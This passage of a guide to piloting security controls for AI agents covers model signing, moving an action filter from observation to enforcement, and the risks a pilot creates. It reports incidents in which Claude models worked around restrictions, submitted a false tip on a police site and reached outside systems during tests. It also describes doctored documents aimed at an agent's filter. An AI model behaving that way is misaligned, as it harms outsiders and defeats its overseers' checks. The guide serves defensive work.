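### Model signing and the gap between phases

Signing model files is the usual example of a deploy-phase control, but the work starts earlier, when the developers finish the model. A program computes a hash of the file, and the developers sign the hash with a private key that only they hold. Anyone with the matching public key can later recompute the hash and check it against the signature. The check fails if even one byte of the model has changed.

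Signing protects a model only if the server checks the signature before running the model. Suppose the invented firm runs a signing pilot with its development team for eight weeks. The developers sign all 12 models they produce, the signing tool never fails, and the team reports complete success. In week nine, an intruder gets into the firm's storage and replaces the document assistant's model with an altered copy. The server downloads and runs the copy because nobody has configured it to check signatures.

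Real organisations behave much like this with ordinary software. All the organisations in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) signed their final products, and ten interviewees regarded signing as a very strong guarantee of where software came from. Yet only three, from two organisations, reported verifying signatures on internal contributions, and none reported doing so for outside contributions.

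AI models have the same problem. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used platform for running models. Before software starts, organisations can have the platform check the container images that hold it. But KServe usually downloads the model afterwards, from a storage address whose contents can change, and doesn't verify it. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but operators have to set up the signature check themselves.

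A server that checks signatures must also reject unsigned files, or an intruder can simply delete the signature. It must accept only signatures made with keys the firm trusts, because an intruder can sign the altered model with their own key. The firm can test this in an afternoon by giving the server three files it should reject: a model with one byte changed, a model without a signature, and a model signed with the wrong key. Requiring signatures complicates rollback, because the firm can no longer return to an older, unsigned model unless it signs that one too or makes an exception that an intruder could also use.

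Trying the check on a real server also shows how much time it adds, which depends on when it runs. In Kliukovkin's measurements, hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. This difference could easily be missed in a pilot on a small model. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) reports that verifying a file of one gibibyte, slightly more than a gigabyte, took 3.3 seconds. At the same speed, a 140-gigabyte model would take about seven minutes, which matters to a firm that starts extra servers whenever demand rises.

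#### When the signed file is not the file that runs

A model can also change between signing and checking. Many people run quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Often someone other than the developer produces the smaller file, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and be sure of getting the same file.

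Signing the smaller file would prove who made it but not that it came faithfully from the original, since a dishonest converter can sign a sabotaged model. Reproducing the file from the original can narrow this gap. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details about how publishers had made their files, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor. A firm that needs a smaller model can avoid much of the difficulty by converting the original itself and signing the result.

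Fine-tuning raises a similar problem because it changes the weights, so the model needs a new signature. Dhekne points out that the software around a model can also change while the model file stays identical, and checking only the file will not detect this.

### When to follow one small system through every phase

The alternative to a single-phase pilot is a thin pilot, which tests a few controls from each phase on one small system. The invented firm could follow one version of the document assistant's model through every phase. It would keep records for the 3,000 training documents, fine-tune the model in the isolated environment, and sign the result together with a list of the documents' hashes. The server would load the model only after checking the signature, and the action filter would monitor it in use. Someone outside the project would then try to trace the model running on the server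 back to the documents. Any step they couldn't trace would reveal a gap that four separate pilots could each have missed.

Intel researchers Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built a prototype, described in *Atlas*, that collects verifiable records of a model's origins and history from training through deployment. It uses trusted hardware and public logs to make the records harder to falsify. They tested its practicality on two case-study pipelines. These tests show that an organisation can connect the phases, but not how many attacks the connection would stop.

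A thin pilot is the better choice when a control in one phase, such as signing or data records, produces something that another phase must use. It is especially useful when different teams own the phases, because each team could otherwise meet its own target while nobody takes responsibility for the handover. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also calls for assessing risk across the whole pipeline, from acquiring data to deploying the model, in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025).

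A thin pilot produces only shallow evidence about each control. Signing one model version once and loading it a dozen times shows little about whether signing would delay a team that releases a new version every day. A thin pilot also needs several teams to cooperate at once, so it takes longer to arrange, and a failure in one phase can stop the rest.

Piloting in a single phase is enough when the control works entirely within that phase. The action filter does, since it can check a proposed payment without anything from the training team. A single phase may also be the only one available. A firm that rents a model over the internet never handles the training data or the model file, so it can pilot controls only on its own use of the model.

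The hypothetical firm would therefore try its filter only in the operate phase, on the document assistant, while its staff learn to run the filter. If the firm also wants to sign its models, it should have the server check signatures from the first day, even if that means signing only one model.

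## Running the pilot from observation to enforcement

The hypothetical firm is testing its action filter on the document assistant for eight weeks. For the first four weeks, the filter runs in observation mode, recording what it would have blocked but blocking nothing. For the last four, the firm enforces the filter's decisions on a growing share of the assistant's work. At each step, someone has to decide whether to continue and leave a record that others can check.

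| Step | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the question | The executive who will decide on wider use | A one-page plan, also signed by the payments agent's owner |
| 2. List users, service accounts, data flows and dependencies | The document assistant's owner | A dated inventory |
| 3. Record a baseline | The pilot's leader | The figures, and how the team obtained them |
| 4. Run in observation mode | The assistant's owner and the head of security | A log of every action, the filter's decision and the version of the rules |
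| 5. Review what the filter would have blocked | A named reviewer in the department that uses the assistant | A label and a cause for each flagged action |
| 6. Correct the rules | One engineer proposes a change and another approves it | A history of changes, with reasons |
| 7. Enforce for a small share of activity | The assistant's owner | A dated approval naming the users affected |
| 8. Enforce fully | The assistant's owner and the head of security | A second approval, listing open exceptions |
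| 9. Rehearse rollback | The head of operations | The time it took and the blocked work recovered |
| 10. Write up | The executive from step 1 | An answer to the question, and a decision |

A smaller organisation may have to combine some of these roles, but the person who writes the rules shouldn't decide alone whether they are good enough.

### The question, the inventory and the baseline

A pilot needs a more specific question than whether the filter works. The firm could ask whether the filter can check everything the document assistant does with no more than 15 false blocks a day, and whether the firm's own staff can run it. The page that states these questions should also list the exit criteria, which are the conditions for extending, changing or stopping the pilot. The payments agent's owner signs the page because the payments team will later have to act on the answers.

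To build the inventory, the firm can extend the list of dependencies it made when it chose the pilot system, adding data flows, users and any missing service accounts (accounts that software uses). Rose and colleagues accept that a complete inventory may be impossible, and suggest that organisations learn to identify newly discovered equipment quickly. Service accounts matter a great deal for an action filter. If a nightly job tells the document assistant to sort incoming files, no person has made a request, so the filter has nothing to compare the assistant's actions with and may flag them all.

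Software can help with the list. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems that NIST built with commercial partners. According to NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, the builders used discovery tools to check what they had installed and to draft a first policy from the traffic they observed. This saves work, but rules drafted from existing traffic may also permit access that nobody should have had.

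The baseline describes how the assistant works before the filter affects it. The firm can take it from the previous month's logs: actions per day by type, how long tasks take, how many tasks staff abandon, how often they undo the assistant's work, and how often they ask for help. If staff abandon 6% of tasks once enforcement begins, the firm needs to know whether the earlier figure was 2% or 6%.

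The firm should record these figures before it connects the filter. If each action has to wait for the filter's decision, the filter slows the assistant even while it blocks nothing. The firm could avoid this by running the filter on a copy of the activity, but then it wouldn't learn how much delay enforcement will add.

### Observation mode

Section 7.3.6 of the NIST zero trust paper gives the standard account of observation mode, which Rose and colleagues call reporting-only. The system grants most requests, and administrators compare the logs with their initial rules to see whether those rules are effective and workable. They also learn what normal activity looks like, which makes unusual activity easier to spot later.

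The first rules are usually incomplete because the people who write them know a system's main uses but probably not the routines particular to one department. Incomplete rules can block legitimate work and, as Rose and colleagues point out, may also leave some accounts with privileges they don't need.

Generic rules for AI agents can be much too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test of such rules on recordings of agents at work. On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks and attacks, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. A run contains many actions, so the share of harmless actions flagged was presumably lower. Even so, few departments would accept a filter that interrupted more than a quarter of their tasks.

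Some basic rules stay in force during observation. For example, Rose and colleagues say the system should still deny requests that fail multifactor authentication or come from internet addresses that attackers are known to control. These rules seldom stop legitimate work and can be written without studying a department's habits. The invented firm would likewise keep all the document assistant's existing protections and continue to block transfers to known malicious sites, leaving only the new filter's uncertain judgements unenforced. Where a lenient mode is impossible, Rose and colleagues advise administrators to watch the logs closely and be ready to change the rules.

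A separate switch for enforcement makes observation mode easier to manage. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that controls a company's use of AI models from several suppliers. The gateway always tracks usage, and administrators turn enforcement on or off for the whole company or for each pilot. They can also test a draft rule against current usage before enabling it. Without this test, a new rule can unexpectedly block people at once because it counts usage that has already accumulated. For example, a monthly limit enabled on the 20th would count all usage since the 1st.

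### Google's BeyondCorp migration

Google moved from observation to enforcement in a large migration called BeyondCorp. It stopped trusting devices merely because they were on its internal network and moved them to a restricted network, where they could reach applications only through gateways that checked each request. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes a monitor that Google installed on user devices to compare their traffic with the restricted network's rules. In logging mode, the monitor recorded traffic that broke the rules but let it through, and in enforcement mode it dropped that traffic.

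Google then moved people in stages:

1. It chose candidates by job, type of work or location.
2. It ran the monitor in logging mode and looked for users and devices with more than 99.9% compliant traffic over 30 consecutive days.
3. It turned on enforcement for those above 99.99%. Users could switch back to logging mode if necessary.
4. After 30 days of successful enforcement, it recorded the device as a strong candidate for the restricted network.

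Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) report in *BeyondCorp*, the project's second article, that the logs also revealed services still running with no clear purpose after Google had supposedly shut them down.

The results were good, at least for productivity. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that once Google had put its browser-based applications behind a gateway, an automatic process moved more than half of its devices within a year. BeyondCorp's share of the issues handled by technical support fell from 0.8% to 0.3%, and the project caused 30% fewer support issues than similar internal changes. In preparation, however, Google spent years installing the system that assigns devices to networks.

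These figures measure disruption, not how many attacks the new network stopped. They come from Google's own staff, and the company has since used what it learned in products it sells. Google also had an unusual advantage because most of its heavily used applications already ran in a browser.

Peck and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of logging first. New devices started on the old, privileged network until Google had analysed their traffic, and people who had not yet moved could keep creating software that broke the new rules. Google eventually reversed the default, site by site, and put every device on the restricted network unless its user's job depended on an application that Google had not yet fixed.

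### What observation mode cannot show

During observation, nobody has a reason to work around the filter. Once it starts blocking, an employee who can't get the assistant to edit a document may paste the text into a public chatbot, which the firm doesn't filter. A sudden drop in use of the assistant after enforcement begins would be a warning sign of this.

Observation also doesn't show what the agent does after it is blocked. It might stop and ask the user, or try the same action five more times. If the filter stops it from moving a file, it might copy the file and delete the original. The observation log contains only what the agent did when nothing was blocked, so the number of flagged actions imperfectly predicts the number of blocks. One early block might prevent forty later flagged actions, or it might cause several retries.

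A flag on an attack also doesn't prove that enforcement would have stopped it. The filter might flag the deletion of a log entry after the agent had already sent out the stolen file. An attacker whose first attempt is blocked may also change the wording and try again. The firm can check whether enforcement works by having a red team attack a test copy of the assistant with enforcement switched on. It should also have someone respond to serious alerts during observation, because the filter will record a real attack without blocking it.

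### Reviewing flagged actions and correcting the rules

The reviewer labels each flagged action as legitimate, outside the user's request, or unclear, and records why the filter flagged it. The reviewer can often settle an unclear case by asking the person who made the request, preferably while that person still remembers what they meant. The reviewer should also check a sample of actions that the filter did not flag, because a log of flagged actions doesn't show what the filter missed.

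The review workload needs a limit. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a proposal for controlling company AI agents, warns that too many low-risk cases can lead teams to bypass a control or approve its requests mechanically. It recommends tracking how long cases wait, how much each reviewer handles, and which reasons for review recur.

One recurring cause can account for many of the false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that looks for plausible but fabricated output from an AI agent in regular use. On its first observation run, the checker mistook repeated star ratings for the repetitive text it was built to catch. The error affected about ten sources and would have recurred every day under enforcement. The developers corrected the rule that day, added a test to stop the error from returning, and reran their existing tests. The checker still passed all six defence tests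 and raised no false alarms in four others. It then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. That is good evidence that the correction removed the daily false alarm, but neither the 26 days nor the ten tests are much evidence of how many faults the checker would miss.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production filter for AI agents. Its developers store each version of the rules as a configuration change that a colleague reviews, so they can correct a rule without reinstalling the software around it. The paper reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2%. The evaluation covered users who attack an agent directly or ask it for things outside its purpose, so these rates are a weak guide to how a filter would handle instructions hidden in a document.

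#### Exceptions

Some legitimate work will violate even a well-corrected rule, so the organisation will need exceptions. At Google, users could request temporary exemptions for work that BeyondCorp did not yet support. Osborn and colleagues gave each exception an owner and an expiry date, which software enforced. Peck and colleagues granted temporary access to essential services that broke the rules only if those services had a concrete plan to comply.

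Even well-managed exceptions have drawbacks. Osborn and colleagues found that exceptions made it harder to explain why the system had denied someone access. Too many announcements about the change also led some users to overestimate its effects and seek exemptions they didn't need.

Suppose the invented firm's lawyers use the document assistant to send contracts to an outside law firm, and the filter keeps flagging this. An exception could cover one folder and one recipient for 30 days, with the head of the legal team as its owner. The filter should keep logging these actions so the invented firm can see whether the exception is still needed and whether anyone is misusing it.

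### A plan for the document assistant

The document assistant takes 14,000 actions a week. The invented results below assume that the filter checks all of them.

| Week | What the firm does | Actions flagged | Legitimate actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves the rules alone and labels every flagged action | 420 | 385 |
| 2 | Corrects the rules and tests them on week 1's actions | 167 | 135 |
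| 3 | Freezes the corrected rules and watches new activity | 106 | 70 |
| 4 | Keeps the rules frozen through the end of the month | 110 | 77 |

Reviewing the flagged actions at two minutes each takes 14 hours in week 1 and less than four in week 4. Most of the improvement comes from adding an archive folder to the list of trusted folders. The assistant saves copies to that folder, which caused 250 of the 385 false alarms in week 1.

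The firm freezes the rules for the last two weeks because rules will do well on the cases that engineers used to correct them. It also schedules the pilot so that week 4 includes the end of the month, when staff produce unusual reports. The pilot will still miss quarterly and annual work, which the firm can partly cover by running the filter over old logs.

The other flagged actions, between 32 and 36 a week, did go beyond the user's request. For instance, the assistant deleted an old draft when someone had asked it only to update the new one. The number of these actions hardly changed as false alarms fell, which suggests that the corrections did not simply make the filter less sensitive. The firm saves these cases and reruns them after every change to the rules.

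By week 4, the filter would make 11 false blocks a day, below the agreed limit of 15 but still far more than Google accepted. A 99.99% standard would allow the document assistant only one false block every five days. Google could often repair the application that broke a rule, but the firm cannot stop its staff from making vague requests. Confidence in two weeks of results depends on the sample size.

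#### Four weeks of enforcement

In week 5, the firm enforces the filter's decisions for one department that accounts for a tenth of the assistant's activity. It should expect about one false block a day, few enough for the reviewer to speak to everyone affected. The firm could instead enforce on a tenth of all actions at random, but then an agent that retried a blocked action would get through nine times out of ten. *VeriWeave Govern* suggests starting with types of action that the team understands well, which is also sensible.

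Once the filter starts blocking actions, users need an explanation. Google's *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* describes the difficulty of giving employees enough detail to resolve a refusal without telling attackers too much. The firm could tell the user which action the filter blocked and whom to contact, but give the agent only a short refusal, because a detailed reason might help an agent that is following planted instructions get around the filter.

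If the department reports three or four false blocks a day instead of one, the team should look for retries and for changes in how people use the assistant. If the count stays near one a day, the firm extends enforcement to half of the activity in week 6 and all of it in weeks 7 and 8. At each extension, it compares task times and abandoned tasks with the baseline.

The firm repeats its rollback rehearsal in week 7, when there is real blocked work to recover. An operator returns the filter to observation mode, checks that the change has taken effect, and completes the legitimate actions the filter blocked that day. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* helps with this check because it reports administrators' saved rules separately from the rules it is enforcing. For a more serious failure, Osborn and colleagues describe how a very small group of Google staff could replay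 a log of changes to restore an earlier working state. They planned for this because a bad enough fault could lock out the support staff who were meant to repair it.

The final write-up answers the original question and lists the rule changes, the exceptions still open, the staff hours spent and anything that went wrong. It should also name the version of the assistant's AI model. Rose and colleagues advise organisations to reassess their rules after major changes to a system, and a new model is surely a major change to an AI agent.

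### Staged proposals for AI systems

Several recent papers recommend a similar progression for AI systems, but three of the most detailed are still largely designs.

*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes a "broker" that checks database queries written by an AI model before they run on a company's security records. The paper sets out five stages, from offline review to help from AI coding agents, and lists the evidence managers need at each. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes an AI system that adjusts a factory's defences as the threat changes. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) describes a system, to be introduced over 12 months, that would find and control all of a company's AI use.

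| Proposal | Before enforcement | First enforcement | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| De La Cruz and colleagues | Offline review, then tests outside live systems | The broker restricts queries from the first live pilot | No live pilot; a design and a plan for evaluating it |
| Ghanem | Training in simulation, then advice to human operators | Passive, reversible actions, such as extra logging | Simulation only |
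| Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi | Three months of finding AI systems, then three of advisory logging | High-risk AI systems | Nothing; no prototype exists |

The proposals use similar words for different things. De La Cruz and colleagues call their first live stage a "shadow-mode pilot", but analysts would actually run queries in it and the broker would actually restrict them, so it is closer to a limited release of an AI assistant than to observation mode. In Ghanem's advisory stage, the system recommends changes and records whether operators accept them, which shows whether they find its advice credible. That would reveal more than a silent log, though operators may reject good advice or accept bad advice.

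Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi would begin enforcement with high-risk systems rather than non-critical ones, after several months in which the control blocks nothing. This order protects the most dangerous systems sooner, but staff would first encounter real blocks where mistakes do the most harm.

Only Ghanem reports performance figures. In 1,000 simulated attacks on a small factory, the share that reached the industrial process fell from 24.7% with fixed defences to 3.3% with the adaptive system, while false alarms rose from 9 to 11 a day. The simulation assumed reliable monitoring data and did not test how real operators would respond in the advisory stage. All three papers agree that observation should come first, but none compares staged enforcement with enforcing a control immediately, so their agreement is weak evidence. The Google migration and the checker's early false alarm are better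 evidence, because in both cases observation revealed real problems before they harmed anyone.

### Common faults and their signs

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | Staff complain that the assistant is slower, and nobody can tell whether it is | Rebuild the baseline from old logs, or disconnect the filter for a week |
| Exceptions that pile up | Owners renew exceptions without giving a reason, and new ones outnumber those that end | Correct the rule behind the most common exception and let the others expire |
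| Rules tuned until alerts vanish | The filter stops flagging the saved cases that it used to catch | Go back to the last version that caught them |
| Endless observation | The decision date has slipped twice and few people still read the log | Enforce, stop, or extend once to answer a named question |

Prolonging observation is not necessarily the cautious choice, because an action filter that only records prevents nothing unless someone responds in time. O'Reilly's *Zero Trust Enforcement* advises organisations to monitor "for as long as possible" while also working on enforcement. That makes sense for finding out what is on a network, since new devices and accounts keep appearing, but it suits an action filter less well. With the earlier invented figures, each extra month before the filter reaches the payments agent costs 0.25% of the cost of a breach, or $5,000 if a breach would cost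 $2 million. The firm might reasonably pay that to see how the filter copes with the end of a quarter, but not merely because people are reluctant to approve enforcement.

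## Security risks that the pilot itself creates

The fictional firm chose its document assistant for the pilot because a mistake there should do little harm. That is true only if the assistant is as harmless as it looks, and the pilot itself can add risk by creating new accounts, a test copy for the red team and a log of what staff ask for. The real incidents below involved an old test system and evaluations of AI models rather than control pilots, but a pilot has many of the same weak points.

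### How a test account led to executives' email

In late November 2023, hackers known as Midnight Blizzard began an attack that reached Microsoft's corporate email through a test system. The US and British governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2024) disclosed the attack in January 2024, and Microsoft (2024) then described the steps for other organisations' security teams:

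1. The attackers tried a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts, a method called password spraying. They made few attempts and sent them through home internet connections, to avoid locking the accounts or attracting notice.
2. A password worked on an account in an old test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that the company did not use for live work. The account had no multifactor authentication.
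3. From there, the attackers found and took over an old test application with high-level access to Microsoft's corporate environment. It used OAuth, a standard that lets software reach data with permissions that a user has granted.
4. They created OAuth applications of their own, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment.
5. Through the old test application, they gave their own applications a role that can open mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.
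6. They signed in to Exchange Online as those applications and took emails and attachments.

Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January, six or seven weeks after it began. The victims included senior executives and staff who worked on cybersecurity and legal matters. The attackers seem to have looked first for what Microsoft knew about them.

The attackers needed only a weak login on a test system and an application with far more access than a test should require, not a flaw in any Microsoft product. Multifactor authentication would probably have stopped them at the second step, and narrower permissions at the third. Microsoft says its current rules would require multifactor authentication if a team set up the same tenant today, so the weakness survived in an older system that the company had left running.

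Although the advice is to put familiar controls on critical systems first, the case shows that test systems need them soon after, because attackers will use whichever system is weakest. Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to old systems immediately, even where this disrupted work.

A pilot can easily leave behind a system like this one. Suppose the invented firm makes a test copy of the document assistant for its red team and, to save time, gives it all the live assistant's permissions. After eight weeks the team moves on, but the copy keeps running with access to real files. A later audit would find a high-privilege account that nobody recognises or uses, which is one of the warning signs Microsoft tells organisations to look for. Microsoft also recommends paying close attention to applications that can act without a signed-in user, and limiting each application to the mailboxes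 it needs. The firm can prevent much of this by giving every pilot account an owner and an expiry date when it creates the account.

### When a test affects strangers

Separating a test system from an organisation's other systems protects the organisation. It does little for outsiders if the AI agent under test can use the internet. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, the company described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models:

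- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

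A pilot that uses live websites can affect people outside the test. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July the model submitted a form saying it might have information about a killing. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Saved copies of the pages would probably have served the test just as well.

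Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The same tendency could lead the document assistant to look for a way around the filter once the invented firm starts enforcing it.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the danger to outside websites but makes tests of web-browsing agents less realistic.

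*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, which Anthropic considers much more severe than these. In those four, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, neither of them knew about the connection until additional monitoring revealed it. The tests ran on equipment separate from Anthropic's internal systems and customer data, but this separation did not protect the other organisations. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that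 Anthropic includes in released versions, so a test copy can be more dangerous than the live product.

These incidents were hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a batch that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

In another case, the testers deliberately turned on internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests. The rate for a capable model given a hacking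 task is a poor guide to how often a document assistant would misbehave, but a firm could easily make the same mistakes when setting up the assistant's connections.

Before each red-team session, someone at the invented firm should use the test copy to try to open an outside website and send an email. The session should start only if both attempts fail. The firm should also block outgoing traffic by default and replace the assistant's address book with invented contacts.

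Monitoring helps if it is fast enough. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had introduced tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Thirty minutes is a long time for an AI agent, which can submit a form in seconds. Fortune (2026) also reported that in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, 15 real systems installed a malicious software package that was available for about an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This design is better where an action could affect outsiders, although it will sometimes stop a legitimate test.

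### Lighter rules for pilots

Organisations often exempt pilots from rules that apply to finished systems, since a full review can cost more than a small trial. US federal policy makes this exemption explicit. Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, from the White House budget office (OMB), sets minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as people's civil rights, access to government services, or public safety. The practices are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and feedback from users and the public.

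Pilot programmes for a proposed use of AI are exempt from these practices on four conditions:

1. The programme is of limited scale and duration.
2. The agency's chief AI officer has certified that the pilot may go forward, and the agency tracks that certification centrally.
3. When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt into and out of the pilot, with sufficient notice to make an informed decision.
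4. The agency applies the minimum risk management practices where practicable.

On paper, the fourth condition removes much of the exemption. But the memorandum does not define "limited" or "practicable", so the agency running the pilot has a lot of discretion. The exemption does not affect security approval, because the memorandum requires agencies to keep following the existing rules for authorising information systems. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also required most agencies to list AI uses in their inventories, even at the pilot stage.

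These conditions concern the limited release of a new AI product. They don't appear to help an agency that wants to try a new filter on high-impact AI already in service, because that system would still have to meet the minimum practices. The opt-out condition would also work badly in a pilot of a security control. Staff with unusual work might opt out, and the pilot would then miss the most informative false blocks. A dishonest employee could also opt out to avoid the filter. An organisation can tell staff about the filter and its log without letting them switch it off.

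At a private firm, the exemption is more likely to be informal. Suppose the invented firm's filter sends each proposed action to an AI model run by an outside supplier. A supplier that handles staff documents would normally need to pass a privacy and security review, but the pilot's leader skips the review because the trial is short. Over eight weeks, the supplier receives text from 112,000 actions. It could leak a personnel file in the first week, however short the trial is.

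The danger grows when the firm extends the pilot and the exemptions along with it. The firm can guard against this by giving each exemption an owner and an expiry date, as it does for exceptions to the filter's rules. If it extends the pilot, someone must approve every exemption again. The firm shouldn't relax rules on personal data or contact with outsiders at all, because one mistake can do serious harm however small the pilot is.

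### The control as a target

Security software usually needs access to the things it protects, and attackers can exploit that access. One of the 15 systems that installed the malicious package was a security company's malware scanner, which presumably installed it for inspection. The installation let Claude obtain and use the company's credentials. A scanner that has to run suspicious software should do so in an isolated environment that holds no real credentials.

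An action filter has similar weaknesses. If it reads documents from outsiders, a doctored invoice can target the filter as well as the agent, for example with a false note that the accountant has already approved the new bank details. An intruder who can edit the rules can add their own account to the trusted list. And if the firm gives the filter access to all three agents' systems to save work later, anyone who breaks into the pilot can also reach payments.

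The filter only has to receive a proposed action and return a decision, so it doesn't need credentials that can open files or send money. During the pilot, it also doesn't need a connection to the payments agent. The firm can make the filter harder to fool by showing it the user's request and the proposed action but as little outside text as possible. This may cause more false blocks, because sometimes only the document explains why an action is legitimate. The firm must also decide what happens if the filter crashes. If the assistant keeps running without it, an attacker can bypass the filter by crashing it. For a pilot on a document assistant, stopping the assistant is safer.

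The filter's log needs protection too. It might include a manager's request to redraft a dismissal letter and a lawyer's questions about a secret merger. Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, points out that people tell AI assistants about confidential work and personal problems, and that an attacker could use this history for blackmail or impersonation. If another department asks for the log, perhaps to check how hard people work, the firm should treat the request as a sign that the log has become valuable for reasons unrelated to the pilot.

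The firm has to record text because the reviewer and the engineers work from it. But after two weeks it could delete all the text except that of the flagged actions and a random 1% of the rest. It would then hold the text of about 1,350 actions from the four weeks of observation, instead of 56,000.

Deletion also makes later investigation harder. Microsoft traced its attackers through its logs, and Anthropic did not find its fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. The firm should keep a brief record of every action for at least a year, including the time, the type of action, the file or address involved, and the filter's decision. This record would show whether the assistant had sent a file to an unknown address, and it would give a thief much less to read.

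### Checking that a system is really non-critical

An organisation chooses a pilot system partly for its low impact and its separation from critical systems. The organisation should check both on the running system before the pilot starts, ideally with someone from outside the pilot team.

1. **Trace what its credentials can reach.** List every account, key and access token that the system or the pilot uses, and find out what each one opens. Then look there for more credentials and for any power to grant permissions, and follow those as well until nothing new appears. In Microsoft's case, the first account was in a test tenant, and corporate email was several steps further on.
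2. **Find out what data it holds.** Search its storage, backups and logs for passwords, bank details and personal information. Include any copies made for the pilot.
3. **Test what it can do outside the organisation.** From the system itself, try to send an email to a test address and submit a form on a website that the organisation owns. List anything it can buy, publish or change through other companies' services.
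4. **Ask who has come to depend on it.** Use a month of logs to identify the people and software that use it most, then ask their managers what would happen if it stopped for a day.

If the first step shows that the document assistant can write to the folder the payments agent reads from, the firm removes that permission and traces the credentials again. If the assistant can't work without the permission, the firm has to choose another pilot system or protect the assistant as a critical system. Finding no route to a critical system is weaker evidence than finding one, since the tester may have missed a route.

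The firm should repeat the check before enforcement begins in week 5, and whenever the assistant gains a tool, a data source or a new group of users. The firm's dependence on the assistant can change without any technical change. In week 6, for instance, the finance department might start using the assistant to list the invoices due for payment. The first three steps would give the same results, but a false block could now make the firm pay its suppliers late.

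After the pilot, the firm deletes the test copy, the temporary accounts and any log text it no longer needs. As a final check, it tries the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work.

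## Measuring the control and deciding how much evidence is enough

After the eight weeks, the executive deciding on wider use needs evidence about both the filter's side effects and its protection. The invented firm's pilot provides far more evidence about side effects, because two weeks of ordinary work are enough to estimate false blocks to within a few a day but show almost nothing about how the filter would perform against an attacker.

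### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the assistant's actions that the filter checked | A full comparison of two logs |
| False blocks | Share of legitimate actions that the filter stops | Real work, with a person labelling what the filter flags |
| Attack success rate | Share of test attacks that achieve their aim | A red team that attacks with the filter off and then on |
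| Added delay and cost | Extra time and money per action | Timings and bills, compared with the baseline |
| Staff hours | Time that people spend on the filter | A time record that staff keep during the pilot |
| Time to detect and respond | Time from the start of an incident until someone contains it | Unannounced drills |
| Workarounds | Ways in which staff avoid the filter | Usage figures and interviews during enforcement |

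Coverage comes first because the filter can't block an action it never receives. Suppose the assistant's own log shows 56,000 actions in 28 days and the filter's log shows 55,400. The gap is only about 1%, but if all 600 missing actions come from the nightly job that sorts incoming files, an attacker could bypass the filter just by sending the firm a file. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the completeness of an agent's records among its recommended measures.

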